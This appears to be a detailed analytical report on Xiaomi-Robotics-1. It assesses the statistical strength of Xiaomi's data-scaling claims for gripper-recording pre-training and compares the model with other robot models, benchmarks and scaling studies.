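Xiaomi does not appear to have published the number of trials behind these success rates, though it gave each model ten trials per task in a separate set of tests on new tasks. The shoe results of 58%, 75% and 92% match 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 trials, but any multiple of 12 would also fit. The sofa results of 80% and 77% require at least 30 attempts per model, for example 24 and 23 successes in 30. Xiaomi may instead have scored that task differently, perhaps by counting each object put away.

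If the shoe task did have 12 trials, 9 successes would be weak evidence of a 75% success rate, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 91%. (If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.) The largest model's advantage on this task, which accounts for its whole lead in the overall score, would be only two more successful attempts.

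Combining the tasks helps. With 12 trials on each of four tasks, a model would have 48 trials in total, and an overall rate of 75% would have an interval from 61% to 85%. For the difference between two models with success rates p₁ and p₂ and n trials each, the margin is approximately

±1.96 √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For the last doubling of data, p₁ is 0.69 and p₂ is 0.75, a gain of 6 points. With n = 48, the margin is 18 points, three times the gain. The table also shows the result for 30 trials per task (120 per model), in case the sofa figures reflect the usual number of trials.

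| Comparison | Measured gain | Interval with 48 trials per model | Interval with 120 trials per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gripper data to 2,500 hours | 27 points | 8 to 46 | 15 to 39 |
| 2,500 to 20,000 hours | 22 points | 3 to 41 | 10 to 34 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 hours | 6 points | −12 to 24 | −5 to 17 |
| 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters | 18 points | 0 to 36 | 7 to 29 |

Even a dozen trials per task would be enough to show that pre-training on gripper recordings helps, and probably enough to show that 20,000 hours are better than 2,500. They would not be enough to show that doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours helped at all. Xiaomi's statement that it found no sign of saturation is accurate, but with so few trials, it could easily have gotten the same numbers even if performance had stopped improving after 10,000 hours.

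Success also rose with every increase in data, from the baseline through all four datasets. If pre-training data made no difference, the five results would have a 1 in 120 chance of falling in this order. Without the baseline, which is the easiest to beat, the chance is 1 in 24. So more data probably helps over this range, though the size of each step is uncertain.

The comparison between data and model size is much less certain. Their effects differ by 1.7 points per doubling, but with 48 trials per model, the margin of error on that difference would be about 11 points. Reducing it to 1.7 points would take roughly 2,000 trials per model. At five minutes per trial, that is about 170 hours of robot time for each of the four models the comparison needs. Xiaomi understandably did not run that many, so its robot trials cannot show whether data or model size mattered more.

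These margins account only for chance in individual trials. Trials in the same room tend to succeed or fail together, so 48 of them are less informative than 48 trials in different rooms. Training also involves chance, because the network starts with some random values and sees the data in a random order. If Xiaomi trained each version only once, part of any difference between two versions could be due to chance in training.

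### Beyond 20,000 hours

Xiaomi stopped these experiments at 20,000 hours, citing its compute budget, so no published result isolates the effect of the other 80,000. Measuring that effect would require comparing the finished model with one trained on 20,000 hours but otherwise prepared in the same way.

The gains in success rate shrank as the data grew, but each doubling cut the failure rate by about the same proportion, 19%. The failure rate fell from 47% to 31% over the first two doublings and to 25% with the third. Going from 20,000 to 100,000 hours takes about 2.3 more doublings, so if this pattern continued, a model trained on 100,000 hours would fail about 15% of the time. But the pattern rests on very few results, each with a wide margin of error, and it may not continue. The extra recordings might equally have added only a point or two to the success rate.

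A scaling law like those for language models would reduce this kind of guesswork. A common form is

E(N, D) = E₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is now the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and E₀ is the error that would remain with an unlimited amount of both. The other four constants determine how quickly the error falls as the model or the dataset grows. If the data term B/D^β is much larger than the size term A/N^α, more data is the better investment. This would give "primary bottleneck" an exact meaning.

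Xiaomi does not fit such an equation, and its experiments produced barely enough results to do so. It trained six models on gripper data. Four were trained on different amounts of data and three had different sizes, with one model in both groups. The equation has five unknown constants, so six results would leave almost no data for checking the fit, and Xiaomi had to stop two of the six runs early. Testing every model size with every dataset would have taken 12 models, but it would also have shown whether larger models benefit more from additional data, as they often do in language.

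Xiaomi Robotics writes on its launch page that robot success rises "steadily and predictably" with data and model size. "Steadily" fairly describes the averages, but the evidence is not enough to support "predictably", because the company has not published a forecast that it made before a larger run and then compared with the outcome.

Xiaomi could have tested a forecast with fairly little extra work, because it had already done the most demanding step, pre-training on the whole corpus. If the finished model is one of the three sizes in the experiment, Xiaomi could have given it the same post-training as the others and had it do the same four chores.

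### More hours or more places

Xiaomi does not explain how it selected the smaller datasets, so it is also unclear what the larger ones contained more of. The selection method could change how the results should be interpreted.

If each training set were a random sample of the corpus, a 2,500-hour set would contain about 60,000 of the 2.4 million episodes, or an average of 35 from each of the 1,700 scenarios. The smallest set would therefore probably include nearly every scenario. Expanding to 20,000 hours would add more recordings from the same places, and the improvement would be evidence that more data alone helps.

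If Xiaomi picked whole scenarios, which average 59 hours each, 2,500 hours would cover about 42 scenarios and 20,000 hours about 340. The number of places would then have risen eightfold along with the hours, and the improvement could come entirely from the added variety. Xiaomi could also have done something in between, such as using recordings in the order they arrived.

If quantity drove the gains, a company could keep sending people back to the same flats, but if variety did, it should spend its money on finding new flats and record less in each. Variety can have a large effect in robot training. According to Goodtech's *Xiaomi-Robotics-U1*, the model Xiaomi released in December to edit robots' camera scenes raised the success rate in unfamiliar settings from 11.1% to 82.2%.

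Xiaomi could separate the two by training one model on 2,500 hours of recordings from 42 scenarios and another on 2,500 hours from all 1,700. This would need no new data and less computing power than Xiaomi's previous runs.

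## Comparisons with other robot models

The experiments on dataset size compared versions of Xiaomi's own model. Xiaomi also tested its model against others on four new tasks with real robots and on four simulated benchmarks. Xiaomi's model had the best average in every comparison, but newer systems have since scored higher on at least two of the benchmarks. It is hard to say how much of the original lead came from the gripper recordings.

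### Learning four new tasks

For the real-robot test, Xiaomi chose tasks that are not in its robot recordings. In phone packing, a robot uses two arms to put a phone and its manual into a box and close the lid. In laundry loading, a mobile robot opens a washing machine, brings the basket over, moves the clothes into the machine, takes the basket away and shuts the door. In printer refilling, a robot passes a stack of paper from one gripper to the other and slides it into the tray. In box packing, a robot puts five named objects into a box.

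Xiaomi fine-tuned Xiaomi-Robotics-1, π0.5 and its own previous model, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, on 144 hours of demonstrations. It then repeated the test with a quarter of the demonstrations for each task, 36 hours in total. Each model had ten trials per task. Xiaomi Robotics published these success rates on the launch page:

| Task | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 36 hours | π0.5, 36 hours | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 144 hours | π0.5, 144 hours |
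|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone packing | 70% | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Printer refilling | 70% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Laundry loading | 80% | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Box packing | 80% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | 75% | 40% | 85% | 53% |

The technical report also covers Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which the launch page leaves out. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had a lower average than Xiaomi-Robotics-1 with both 36 and 144 hours of data. With 36 hours, it never completed the laundry task and refilled the printer in at most two of ten trials. With 144 hours, it packed the box every time, as did the other two models.

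Each task had ten trials, so one success changes the success rate by 10 percentage points. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 led by one success in box packing with 36 hours, and its apparent decline in printer refilling with four times as many demonstrations was also a difference of one success.

The overall rates are more reliable because they combine 40 trials per model. With 36 hours of demonstrations, the rate was 75% for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (95% confidence interval 60% to 86%) and 40% for π0.5 (26% to 55%). The gap was 35 points, with an interval of about 15 to 55. With 144 hours, it was about 33 points, with an interval of about 13 to 52. The new model was very probably better at these tasks, but its advantage could be modest or very large. Xiaomi published no intervals, and The Decoder repeated the 75% and 40% without the number of trials.

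Xiaomi-Robotics-1 also did better with 36 hours of demonstrations (75%) than π0.5 did with 144 hours (53%). This is the strongest evidence for Xiaomi's claim that its model needs fewer demonstrations, though the interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 43 points.

The rival models often completed part of a task even when they failed to finish it. Xiaomi also scored each trial by the share of steps completed, and π0.5 averaged 66% on this measure in the 36-hour comparison, against 90% for Xiaomi-Robotics-1. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 scored 96% on the laundry task, which implies that the robot completed four of the five steps in both of its failed trials.

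The comparison is a poor test of the handheld-gripper corpus because Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had other advantages over π0.5. Xiaomi fine-tuned it after post-training it mostly on the company's own robots, so the four tasks were new to it but the robots probably weren't. π0.5 had presumably never controlled those robots, and it was over a year old. Xiaomi also trained π0.5 with Physical Intelligence's standard procedure, whereas both Xiaomi models used the company's own method for keeping the robot moving smoothly while the model computes. These differences don't matter to a buyer who just wants the best model for a Xiaomi robot.

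### Four simulated benchmarks

Simulated tests are easier to repeat, and other developers had already published results on them. Xiaomi reported the following success rates in July:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 24 kitchen tasks with one arm | 74.5% | 72.6% |
| RoboCasa365 | 50 kitchen tasks for a mobile robot, including unfamiliar combinations of steps | 57.4% | 46.6% |
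| VLABench | following instructions despite new objects, changed textures and implied requests | 59.1% | 53.2% |
| RoboDojo | 42 tasks with two arms, covering generalisation, precision, long tasks, memory and new kinds of request | 13.93% | 8.80% |

The abstract of the technical report's first version gives 57.6% for RoboCasa365, but the launch page and the leaderboard have 57.4%.

Xiaomi's 1.9-point lead on RoboCasa could be due to chance. Xiaomi ran 2,400 trials, and if the runner-up ran as many, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.5 points. The other three leads are too large to be explained this way.

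On RoboCasa365, Xiaomi's model scored 80.2% on single skills such as opening a drawer, slightly above the 79.4% of the runner-up, ABot-M0.6. Its lead was much larger on composite tasks that did not appear in the training data, where it scored 32.1% against 7.9%. These tasks make up 16 of the 50 but account for about 70% of the overall lead. The best earlier result on them was 14.9%, from a model by Alibaba's Qwen team that scored well below ABot-M0.6 overall.

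That is the most impressive of the benchmark results, because Xiaomi hoped varied pre-training would let the model recombine familiar skills. However, only the combinations were new. According to StellarEdge AI's *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), the standard leaderboard evaluates trained models in the benchmark's pre-training kitchens, and a separate set of ten kitchens is used for tests in unfamiliar places. The 57.4% is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do in a new home.

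Results for the same ability were weaker on the RoboDojo benchmark. Its "Open" category has eight tasks with unfamiliar requests. *RoboDojo* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, explains that the training data includes the necessary skills in other contexts. Xiaomi's model succeeded in 3.58% of these trials, about twice the rate of π0.5, the next best model in Xiaomi's comparison. It led every category except memory, where it had no access to earlier images.

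Outside researchers have confirmed the RoboCasa365 result. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Xiaomi's model on 200 scenes, and it succeeded in 57.5% of them. They also ran four other models on 50 of those scenes. Xiaomi's model succeeded in 60% of the 50, and the others succeeded in between 16% (π0.5) and 40% (RLDX-1). *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes another rerun, with 1,000 trials per model, in which Xiaomi's model, π0.5 and RLDX-1 matched or came close to their official scores.

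### Where the leaderboards stand now

Xiaomi's lead on RoboCasa365 lasted longer than its lead on RoboDojo. *Axiom-0* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard from 3 October, when Xiaomi was second with 57.4%, behind Paimon-0 with 58.1%. The paper's own model reached 62.3%. In November, Shen and colleagues listed 62.6% for minionx, the best VLA model running on its own, and 85.6% for HexaShell, the overall leader.

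Two models had passed Xiaomi's on RoboDojo by 15 September. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports 23.6% for the leader, PatchWAM, and 19.3% for the runner-up. By about 1 November, the top eight entries that use a trained robot model all scored at least 27%, roughly twice Xiaomi's rate.

It is less clear who leads RoboDojo now. StellarEdge AI ranks its own Auriga system first, with 57.7%. *HexaShell* (2026) lists Q0-Preview, which is missing from StellarEdge's table, as the highest-ranked rival on 30 October. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reports an official result of 84.4%, far above Auriga and the leading trained models. Whichever ranking is right, Xiaomi's model is no longer near the top.

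Many of the new leaders are agents rather than trained robot models. In these agents, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, interprets the camera images and moves the simulated arm by calling software tools or writing short programs. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes an early test in which Astra reached 22.5% on RoboDojo without any robot training, higher than any pre-trained robot model listed at the time.

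This casts some doubt on the idea that scarce robot data is the main limit on robots, but the agents had advantages that a household robot would not. In StellarEdge's RoboDojo tests, the simulation paused while Astra generated each response, and Astra could respond up to 170 times per trial. HexaShell scored 85.6% on RoboCasa365 with the help of a page of notes for each task, drawn from earlier runs. Without task-specific preparation, it scored 59.3%, barely more than Xiaomi's model.

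StellarEdge also found that Astra could plan tasks much more reliably than it could carry them out. It succeeded in 76.2% of 210 trials when the researchers let it move objects directly, without the arm, but only 22.5% of the time when it had to control the arm through a simple interface. It often missed a grasp by a few millimetres or hit the rim of a container. A model could plausibly learn this kind of control from recorded movements. In RoboDojo's precision tasks, GO-3 Nano Preview, which combines an agent with a trained movement model, succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 38.5% for Auriga.

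### How much of the lead came from the corpus

To measure the effect of the gripper recordings, Xiaomi would need to run the same tests on versions of its model trained with and without them. It already had a version without them, the baseline from its household trials, but it reports no fine-tuning or benchmark results for that version. Testing it on the four new tasks would have taken another 40 trials for each amount of demonstration data.

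The models on a leaderboard differ in size, design, robot data and training method, so any of these could explain a lead. They also train on demonstrations from the benchmark. Xiaomi used 100 demonstrations per task for RoboCasa365. The usual training set for RoboDojo has 3,500 demonstrations from 35 tasks, according to *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026). A model that makes better use of these demonstrations could win without better pre-training.

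Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is the closest to a fair comparison because the same company built it five months earlier. It succeeded in 4.18% of RoboDojo trials, less than a third of Xiaomi-Robotics-1's rate. But Xiaomi's own robot recordings also grew nearly tenfold between the two versions, so the improvement could have come from the handheld-gripper data, the additional robot data or both.

ERVLA, the runner-up on VLABench, shares several authors with Xiaomi-Robotics-1, and Xiaomi reused ERVLA's method of training the model to write out its reasoning. Half of Xiaomi-Robotics-1's lead over ERVLA comes from the trials with changed textures, where it succeeded 62.6% of the time and ERVLA 47.4%. This fits the idea that recordings from many places make a model less sensitive to how things look. ERVLA did slightly better in the trials with harder instructions.

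Results on the unfamiliar combinations in RoboCasa365 are harder to interpret. The model may have learned from the corpus to connect many descriptions with many movements, which would help it combine steps in new ways. Qwen3-VL's knowledge from the web could have the same effect, even in a model that had never trained on gripper recordings.

The remaining failures suggest that more recordings would solve only part of the problem. Shen and colleagues examined 193 of the model's failed RoboCasa365 trials. They estimated that 53% were physical failures, such as missed grasps, and that in another 43% the robot chose the wrong object or lost track of the task. When the robot was asked to put two pieces of broccoli into a pot and then stir, it added one and started stirring. Training on short clips may do little to teach a model to keep track of the steps that remain.

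The researchers then had GPT-6 Astra watch the robot, reword the instruction when progress stalled and occasionally take over the arm. Success on the 200 scenes rose from 57.5% to 70.5%, a gain of 13 points (interval 6.5 to 19.5). Repeating the original instruction every eight seconds gave 56.5%. Xiaomi's model did not change, so better supervision can fix some of its failures without new robot data.

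## Other studies of how robot models improve with data

In November 2025, eight months before Xiaomi's launch, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* introduced a robot model pre-trained on 270,000 hours of similar recordings, more than Xiaomi's 100,000. One of the announcement's section headings is "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Several other groups have since measured how robot models improve with data. They mostly agree that more data helps, but some of their results suggest that the content of the recordings matters as much as the number of hours.

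FastUMI-100K is named for its 100,000 trajectories, each 6 to 25 seconds long. Liu and colleagues put the total at 600 hours, so Xiaomi's 100,000-hour corpus is more than 160 times as long. A different team, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), recorded over 10,000 hours with about 100 redesigned UMI grippers for *RDT2*. Simple AI's *HiFi-UMI* (2026) describes a collection of over 20,000 hours.

| Dataset | Hours | Places | Hours per place |
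|---|---|---|---|
| FastUMI-100K | 600 | 5 collection environments | 120 |
| RDT2 | over 10,000 | over 100 homes | about 100 |
| HiFi-UMI | over 20,000 | over 480 scenes | about 42 |
| Xiaomi's corpus | over 100,000 | over 1,700 scenarios | about 59 |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces | – |

These groups may count places differently, so the last column is only a rough guide, but it suggests that Xiaomi's ratio of hours to places is fairly typical.

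### Generalist's larger datasets

Generalist pre-trained versions of GEN-0 on different amounts of data, then trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks, which ranged from building with Lego to packing fast food. The more pre-training data a version had, the better it predicted movements on all 16. The error followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here D is the number of trajectories in pre-training, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. Under this law, every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same proportion. If α were 0.25, for example, each doubling would cut it by 16%. Generalist uses the law to forecast how much data a customer's task would need, which is closer to "predictable" improvement than anything Xiaomi has published. However, the law implies that enough data would bring the error down to zero. That can't be right if people do the same task in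 different ways, so the law probably holds only over a limited range.

Success on real robots also rose with pre-training data. In these tests, Generalist used only 5.6 hours of demonstrations per task and compared the models blind. The highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, came from combining the full pre-training dataset with more than 550 hours of demonstrations for the task, so task data was still needed even with a very large pre-training dataset.

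How much the data helped also depended on model size. The 1-billion-parameter model stopped improving early in pre-training, while the 6- and 7-billion-parameter models kept improving. Data can therefore be the main constraint for a large model but not for a small one trained on the same recordings.

In April 2026, Generalist announced GEN-1, with more than 500,000 hours of pre-training data from devices that people wear while they work. The company says that neither model's pre-training included robot data. It published these success rates for three tasks:

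| Task | No pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is the clearer evidence for pre-training, because the model that scored 19% was a version of GEN-0 without pre-training. Xiaomi measured a similar improvement over its own baseline. The rise from 64% to 99% came with nearly twice as much data, but Generalist also changed the pre-training method, added reinforcement learning (letting the model improve through its own attempts) and changed how the model runs on the robot. Any of these changes could account for much of the improvement.

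GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data per task, and folded more than 200 boxes in a row without help. These results are strong evidence that recordings of people can prepare a model for reliable work. But doing one job hundreds of times is different from doing chores in an unfamiliar home, so GEN-1's 99% success rate isn't comparable with the rates in Xiaomi's household trials.

### A scaling law for gripper recordings

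RDT2 is closer to Xiaomi's project, since it used UMI grippers and a model of similar size. Liu and colleagues, who work at Tsinghua University, also fitted the kind of equation that Xiaomi did not. They trained models of four sizes for one pass through the data and recorded the training error along the way. Each recording was new to the model when it came up, so the error indicates how well the model handles unseen data. The result was

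L(N, D) ≈ 2.11 + 4,375/N^0.44 + 179/D^0.225

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the small units into which the software divides images, text and movements. Doubling the data cuts the last term by about 14%, and doubling the model's size cuts the middle one by about 26%.

Whether doubling the model or the data lowers the error more depends on the size of each term as well as these percentages. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the middle term is about 0.20, and doubling the model would lower the error by about 0.05. Doubling the data would lower it more only if the dataset had fewer than roughly 850 billion tokens. For 10,000 hours of recordings, that threshold works out to about 24,000 tokens per second, and whether a dataset is above or below it depends largely on how many camera images the model processes each second. So even with an exact scaling law,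 data is the main constraint only up to a certain dataset size, which grows with the model.

The law also describes prediction error, not whether a robot completes its task. Liu and colleagues tested that separately by running the model on robot arms without training it on any robot data, which Xiaomi has not reported doing. The robots had to pick up and place objects, wipe a table, press buttons and shake things. The arms, objects, rooms and wording of the instructions were new to the model.

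It could do these simple tasks some of the time, though the researchers describe the success rate as "not high". Skills learned from gripper recordings alone can therefore transfer to a new arm, at least if the arm has the same model of gripper and camera as the handheld device. The rooms were three controlled laboratory scenes, so the result is weaker evidence about performance in homes.

The researchers repeated the picking task 1,000 times to see when the measured success rate settled down. They then chose 256 trials for later experiments, a number few robot studies reach. This gives a single success rate a margin of error of at most about 6 percentage points.

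After fine-tuning, RDT2 folded cloth successfully 77% of the time, compared with 36% for π0.5, and opened a zip 45% of the time, compared with 13% for π0.5. The two models differ in design as well as data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Xiaomi's own tests against π0.5 have the same weakness.

### Hours or variety

The idea that new places and objects help more than repeated demonstrations goes back to imitation-learning experiments in 2024. Later experiments mostly support it, though few separate the effect of variety from the effect of the amount of data.

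Generalist writes that quality and diversity matter "more than sheer volume", based on large-scale experiments with GEN-0. It published results for eight pre-training datasets from three suppliers. In some datasets people did specific tasks, in others they could do anything, and the rest were in between. With one supplier, prediction error was 0.6% to 1.0% lower for the do-anything data than for the specific-task data, depending on the type of test. Switching to another supplier's specific-task data lowered the error by 1.1% to 1.6%.

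The supplier thus made slightly more difference than the openness of the tasks, which suggests that careful recording may be as valuable as variety. But these differences are tiny, and Generalist gives no margin of error or dataset sizes for them. Mixing two kinds of data from the same supplier gave a higher prediction error than either kind alone. The mixture did better on all three types of test by a second measure, which penalises a model for movements unlike the recorded one. The results show that the choice of recordings matters, but they don't establish that variety is more useful than volume.

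The measured benefit of more data also depends on the test. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) saved copies of a model at several points during one pass through its robot data, then adapted each copy to the same simulated tasks. On LIBERO, a standard benchmark, success stayed between 98.1% and 98.95% as pre-training continued. On LIBERO-Plus, a version that varies conditions such as lighting and camera angle, success rose from 79% to 94%.

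The second benchmark shows that further pre-training was still making the model less sensitive to its surroundings, although the first benchmark alone would suggest that the model had all the data it needed. Each result comes from a single training run, and later copies of the model had trained for longer and on more data. Still, the 14-point gain is hard to dismiss, and it supports Xiaomi's decision to test its models in unfamiliar rooms.

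Variety can also mean different kinds of physical contact. Simple AI pre-trained a model on 4,000 hours of its gripper recordings and tested its predictions on ten tasks it had not seen. The benefit of pre-training depended more on whether the recordings covered a similar kind of interaction than on whether they included the same objects. If this holds for other models, adding new ways of handling objects may help more than adding more objects. Xiaomi's unpublished list of tasks would then be more informative than its total number of hours.

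*HIL-UMI* (2026) goes further, arguing that collectors should look for gaps in what a model has learned instead of aiming for general coverage. Its software detects situations that are unfamiliar to the current model, and people then record demonstrations of them with a handheld gripper. This makes sense once a model is reasonably good, because most untargeted recordings would show things it can already do. It would be harder to apply to a corpus like Xiaomi's, most of which was presumably recorded before there was a model to test.

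### Replacing the robot data

Xiaomi still used more than 7,200 hours of its own robot recordings after pre-training. Simple AI tested whether a developer could also fine-tune without robot data.

The HiFi-UMI device is more accurate than earlier ones, with a position error of about 3 millimetres. Cameras on the wearer's head track both hands, and all the sensors share one timing signal. The researchers fine-tuned three existing models on gripper recordings alone and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on demonstrations that people recorded by steering the test robot. The four tasks were wiping a stain, folding a shirt, inserting a remote control into a box and sorting fruit from vegetables.

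The gripper-trained versions scored 2.5 points lower, 3.1 points higher and 0.6 points lower than those trained on teleoperated data. Each version had 40 trials per task, or 160 in total, so the margin of error on each difference is about 10 points. The two kinds of data may therefore work equally well, or either may have a moderate advantage. A large gap is unlikely because all three differences are so small.

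Each gripper-trained version learned from 3,200 demonstrations per task and each teleoperation-trained version from about 300, so a gripper demonstration was not necessarily as good as a robot demonstration. But a gripper demonstration took only about 11 to 22 seconds to record, compared with 36 to 84 seconds on the robot. Recording ten times as many demonstrations therefore took only about three times as many hours, and may be worth the cost, especially since nobody has to buy or maintain a robot to do it. The gripper data came from other places, while the teleoperated data came from the test room, which should have favoured teleoperation.

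Simple AI attributes the result to accurate recording, but it did not test a less accurate version of the same data. Its robot had the same gripper and wrist cameras as the handheld device. It also stood still, while some of Xiaomi's robots have to drive. The study therefore weakens the case for using robot data more for tabletop work than for tidying a living room.

Pre-training on the 4,000 hours raised real-robot success by 18.1 points, give or take about 10, for the one model that Simple AI tested, and let it match its earlier performance with a quarter of the task data. Like Xiaomi's baseline, the comparison model had no previous training on movements, so part of the gain may come simply from more training. The prediction error followed a power law with α = 0.268, so each doubling of the data cut it by about 17%. Simple AI's result agrees with Xiaomi's main finding that gripper recordings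 are useful in pre-training, but makes the robot data look less essential.

*EWAM* (2026) compares pre-training on recordings of people with pre-training on robot data. The researchers then trained both versions on the same 60 robot demonstrations and 30 human ones. The version pre-trained on human data succeeded in 60% of real-robot trials, and the version pre-trained on robot data in 40%. Another version, pre-trained on robot data and then trained on 90 robot demonstrations, reached 70%. Human data was the better starting point in this test, but using more robot demonstrations in the later training may have helped more. The success rates are round enough to have come from as few as ten trials each, so a larger test could easily change the order.

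Orca, the BAAI model that matched π0.5 on five tasks, learned from plain video without measured movements. Its 125,000-hour dataset is longer than Xiaomi's, so the result is not evidence that volume is unimportant. At most, it suggests that plain video, which is cheaper to collect, can work as well as video with measured movements. Because Orca and π0.5 differ in more than their data, the tie doesn't show how much each hour of video contributed.

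*Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Amir and colleagues, 2026) went further and used no recordings of the physical world in pre-training. The researchers generated sequences from mathematical models of control problems and trained a network to continue them. The network could then predict some movements of real robots after seeing examples in its input. A network trained on real robot data with the same amount of computing did better, but only on the datasets it had trained on. The study tested only prediction, not whether a robot could complete a task. Its results suggest that training on robot data partly makes a model familiar with particular datasets, and that synthetic sequences can teach some of the more general structure.

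### Xiaomi's edited camera images

Xiaomi has also tried to get more variety from its existing recordings. The day before it released Xiaomi-Robotics-1, it released Xiaomi-Robotics-U0, which can change how scenes in robot recordings look. Zheng (2026), in *小米开源具身生成大模型U0，要给机器人批量“造数据”*, explains that developers can alter the lighting, materials and background without setting up the scene again, but cautions that such models cannot fully replace real robot data.

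Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* (2026) describes a method for changing the background, work surface and lighting in recorded camera images. Software estimates how far away everything is in each image. A language model writes 1,000 alternative descriptions of the background, work surface and lighting, and U0 repaints the image to match a random combination while keeping the distances the same. The gripper and the object stay in place, so the recorded movement is still correct for the new image.

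Xiaomi trained π0.5 to store earphones, fold a towel and pack a box, using about 40 hours of demonstrations for each task. Adding repainted images raised the success rate in unfamiliar conditions from 36.9% to 63.2%, with all other training settings unchanged.

The December successor, Xiaomi-Robotics-U1, produced a much larger gain from much less data. This time, Xiaomi fine-tuned Xiaomi-Robotics-1, as DoNews (2026), in *小米发布具身领域模型 Xiaomi-Robotics-U1*, reports. The five tasks were shelving books, boxing a phone, putting away seasoning bottles, bagging fruit and charging earphones. Xiaomi had between one and eight hours of real demonstrations for each. MyDrivers (2026), in *小米发布具身领域新模型*, gives the average success rates:

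| Test surroundings | Real demonstrations only | With edited images added |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the demonstrations | 66.7% | 86.7% |
| Unfamiliar | 11.1% | 82.2% |

Xiaomi ran 120 trials in total. The percentages are consistent with 45 trials per model in unfamiliar surroundings, with successes rising from 5 to 37, and 15 per model in the original surroundings, with successes rising from 10 to 13. If those counts are right, the gain in unfamiliar surroundings is 71 points, with an interval of about 57 to 86, which is far too large to be chance. The 20-point gain in the original surroundings is only three more successes and could be chance.

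For the seasoning bottles and the fruit, one hour of real demonstrations was enough to reach 88.9% in unfamiliar surroundings, up from zero. Xiaomi's fruit demonstration had a new tablecloth, coloured light and clutter. The robot trained only on real demonstrations put a binder clip and a power bank in the bag along with the fruit, but after training on edited images, it left them alone.

The edited images showed the model the same human movements in more varied scenes. A model trained on an hour of demonstrations from one table can learn to rely on irrelevant details, such as the colour of the tablecloth or the fact that everything on the table is fruit. When those details vary but the correct movement stays the same, they no longer help the model predict the movement. For these tasks, the data mainly lacked visual variety, and Xiaomi made up most of the shortfall with computing power instead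 of more hours of recording.

The test varied tablecloths, lighting and clutter, which U1 is good at changing, so it favoured this method. Edited images would probably help less with a higher table, a heavier bottle or a drawer that opens differently, because these require new movements. The French news site Le Fil Robotique gives a much smaller gain in simulation, from 4.4% to 16.3%, in *Xiaomi-Robotics-U1* (2026), a machine-written summary of Xiaomi's report. So edited images don't reliably raise success rates above 80%.

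The technique may not require a special robot model either. On Xiaomi's test of 336 image edits, U1 scored 6.56 out of 10, and Nano Banana 2.1, a general-purpose image editor, scored 6.52. Xiaomi tested only U1's edited images in training, so small inconsistencies between camera views may make Nano Banana 2.1's images less useful for that purpose.

### Why the December result does not contradict the July one

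The 11.1% result looks awkward for Xiaomi. In July, versions of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 pre-trained on at most 20,000 hours of gripper recordings succeeded in up to 79% of chores in unfamiliar places, but in December the same line of models failed almost every time when the surroundings changed.

The tests differed in the last stage of training. Before the July trials, Xiaomi post-trained its models on a varied selection of robot recordings that it had collected in real homes and that included the tested chores. In December, the model learned different tasks, each from a few hours of demonstrations, and the surroundings in those demonstrations evidently varied too little to prepare it for new ones. Both results can be right, because a model can do well after broad robot training and badly after narrow fine-tuning.

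In July, Xiaomi varied the amount of gripper data in pre-training and gave every model the same post-training, while in December it varied only the images used in fine-tuning. The July experiment shows that pre-training data helps when the later robot data is varied, and the December one shows that pre-training on recordings from many places doesn't protect a model when the later data is narrow.

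This matters most to customers who adapt the model to their own tasks. Much like Xiaomi in December, they are likely to have a few hours of demonstrations from one room rather than thousands of hours from many homes. They may benefit more from varying their fine-tuning data than from choosing a model with a larger pre-training dataset.

It is harder to tell how much the 100,000-hour corpus contributed to the 82.2%. Xiaomi could find out by using the same edited images to fine-tune a version without gripper pre-training. In the U0 test, π0.5 also improved considerably with repainted images, so they can help a model that never trained on Xiaomi's corpus. But Xiaomi-Robotics-1 improved more, with one to eight hours of demonstrations per task instead of 40, which could be because of the corpus, the newer editing model or the different tasks.
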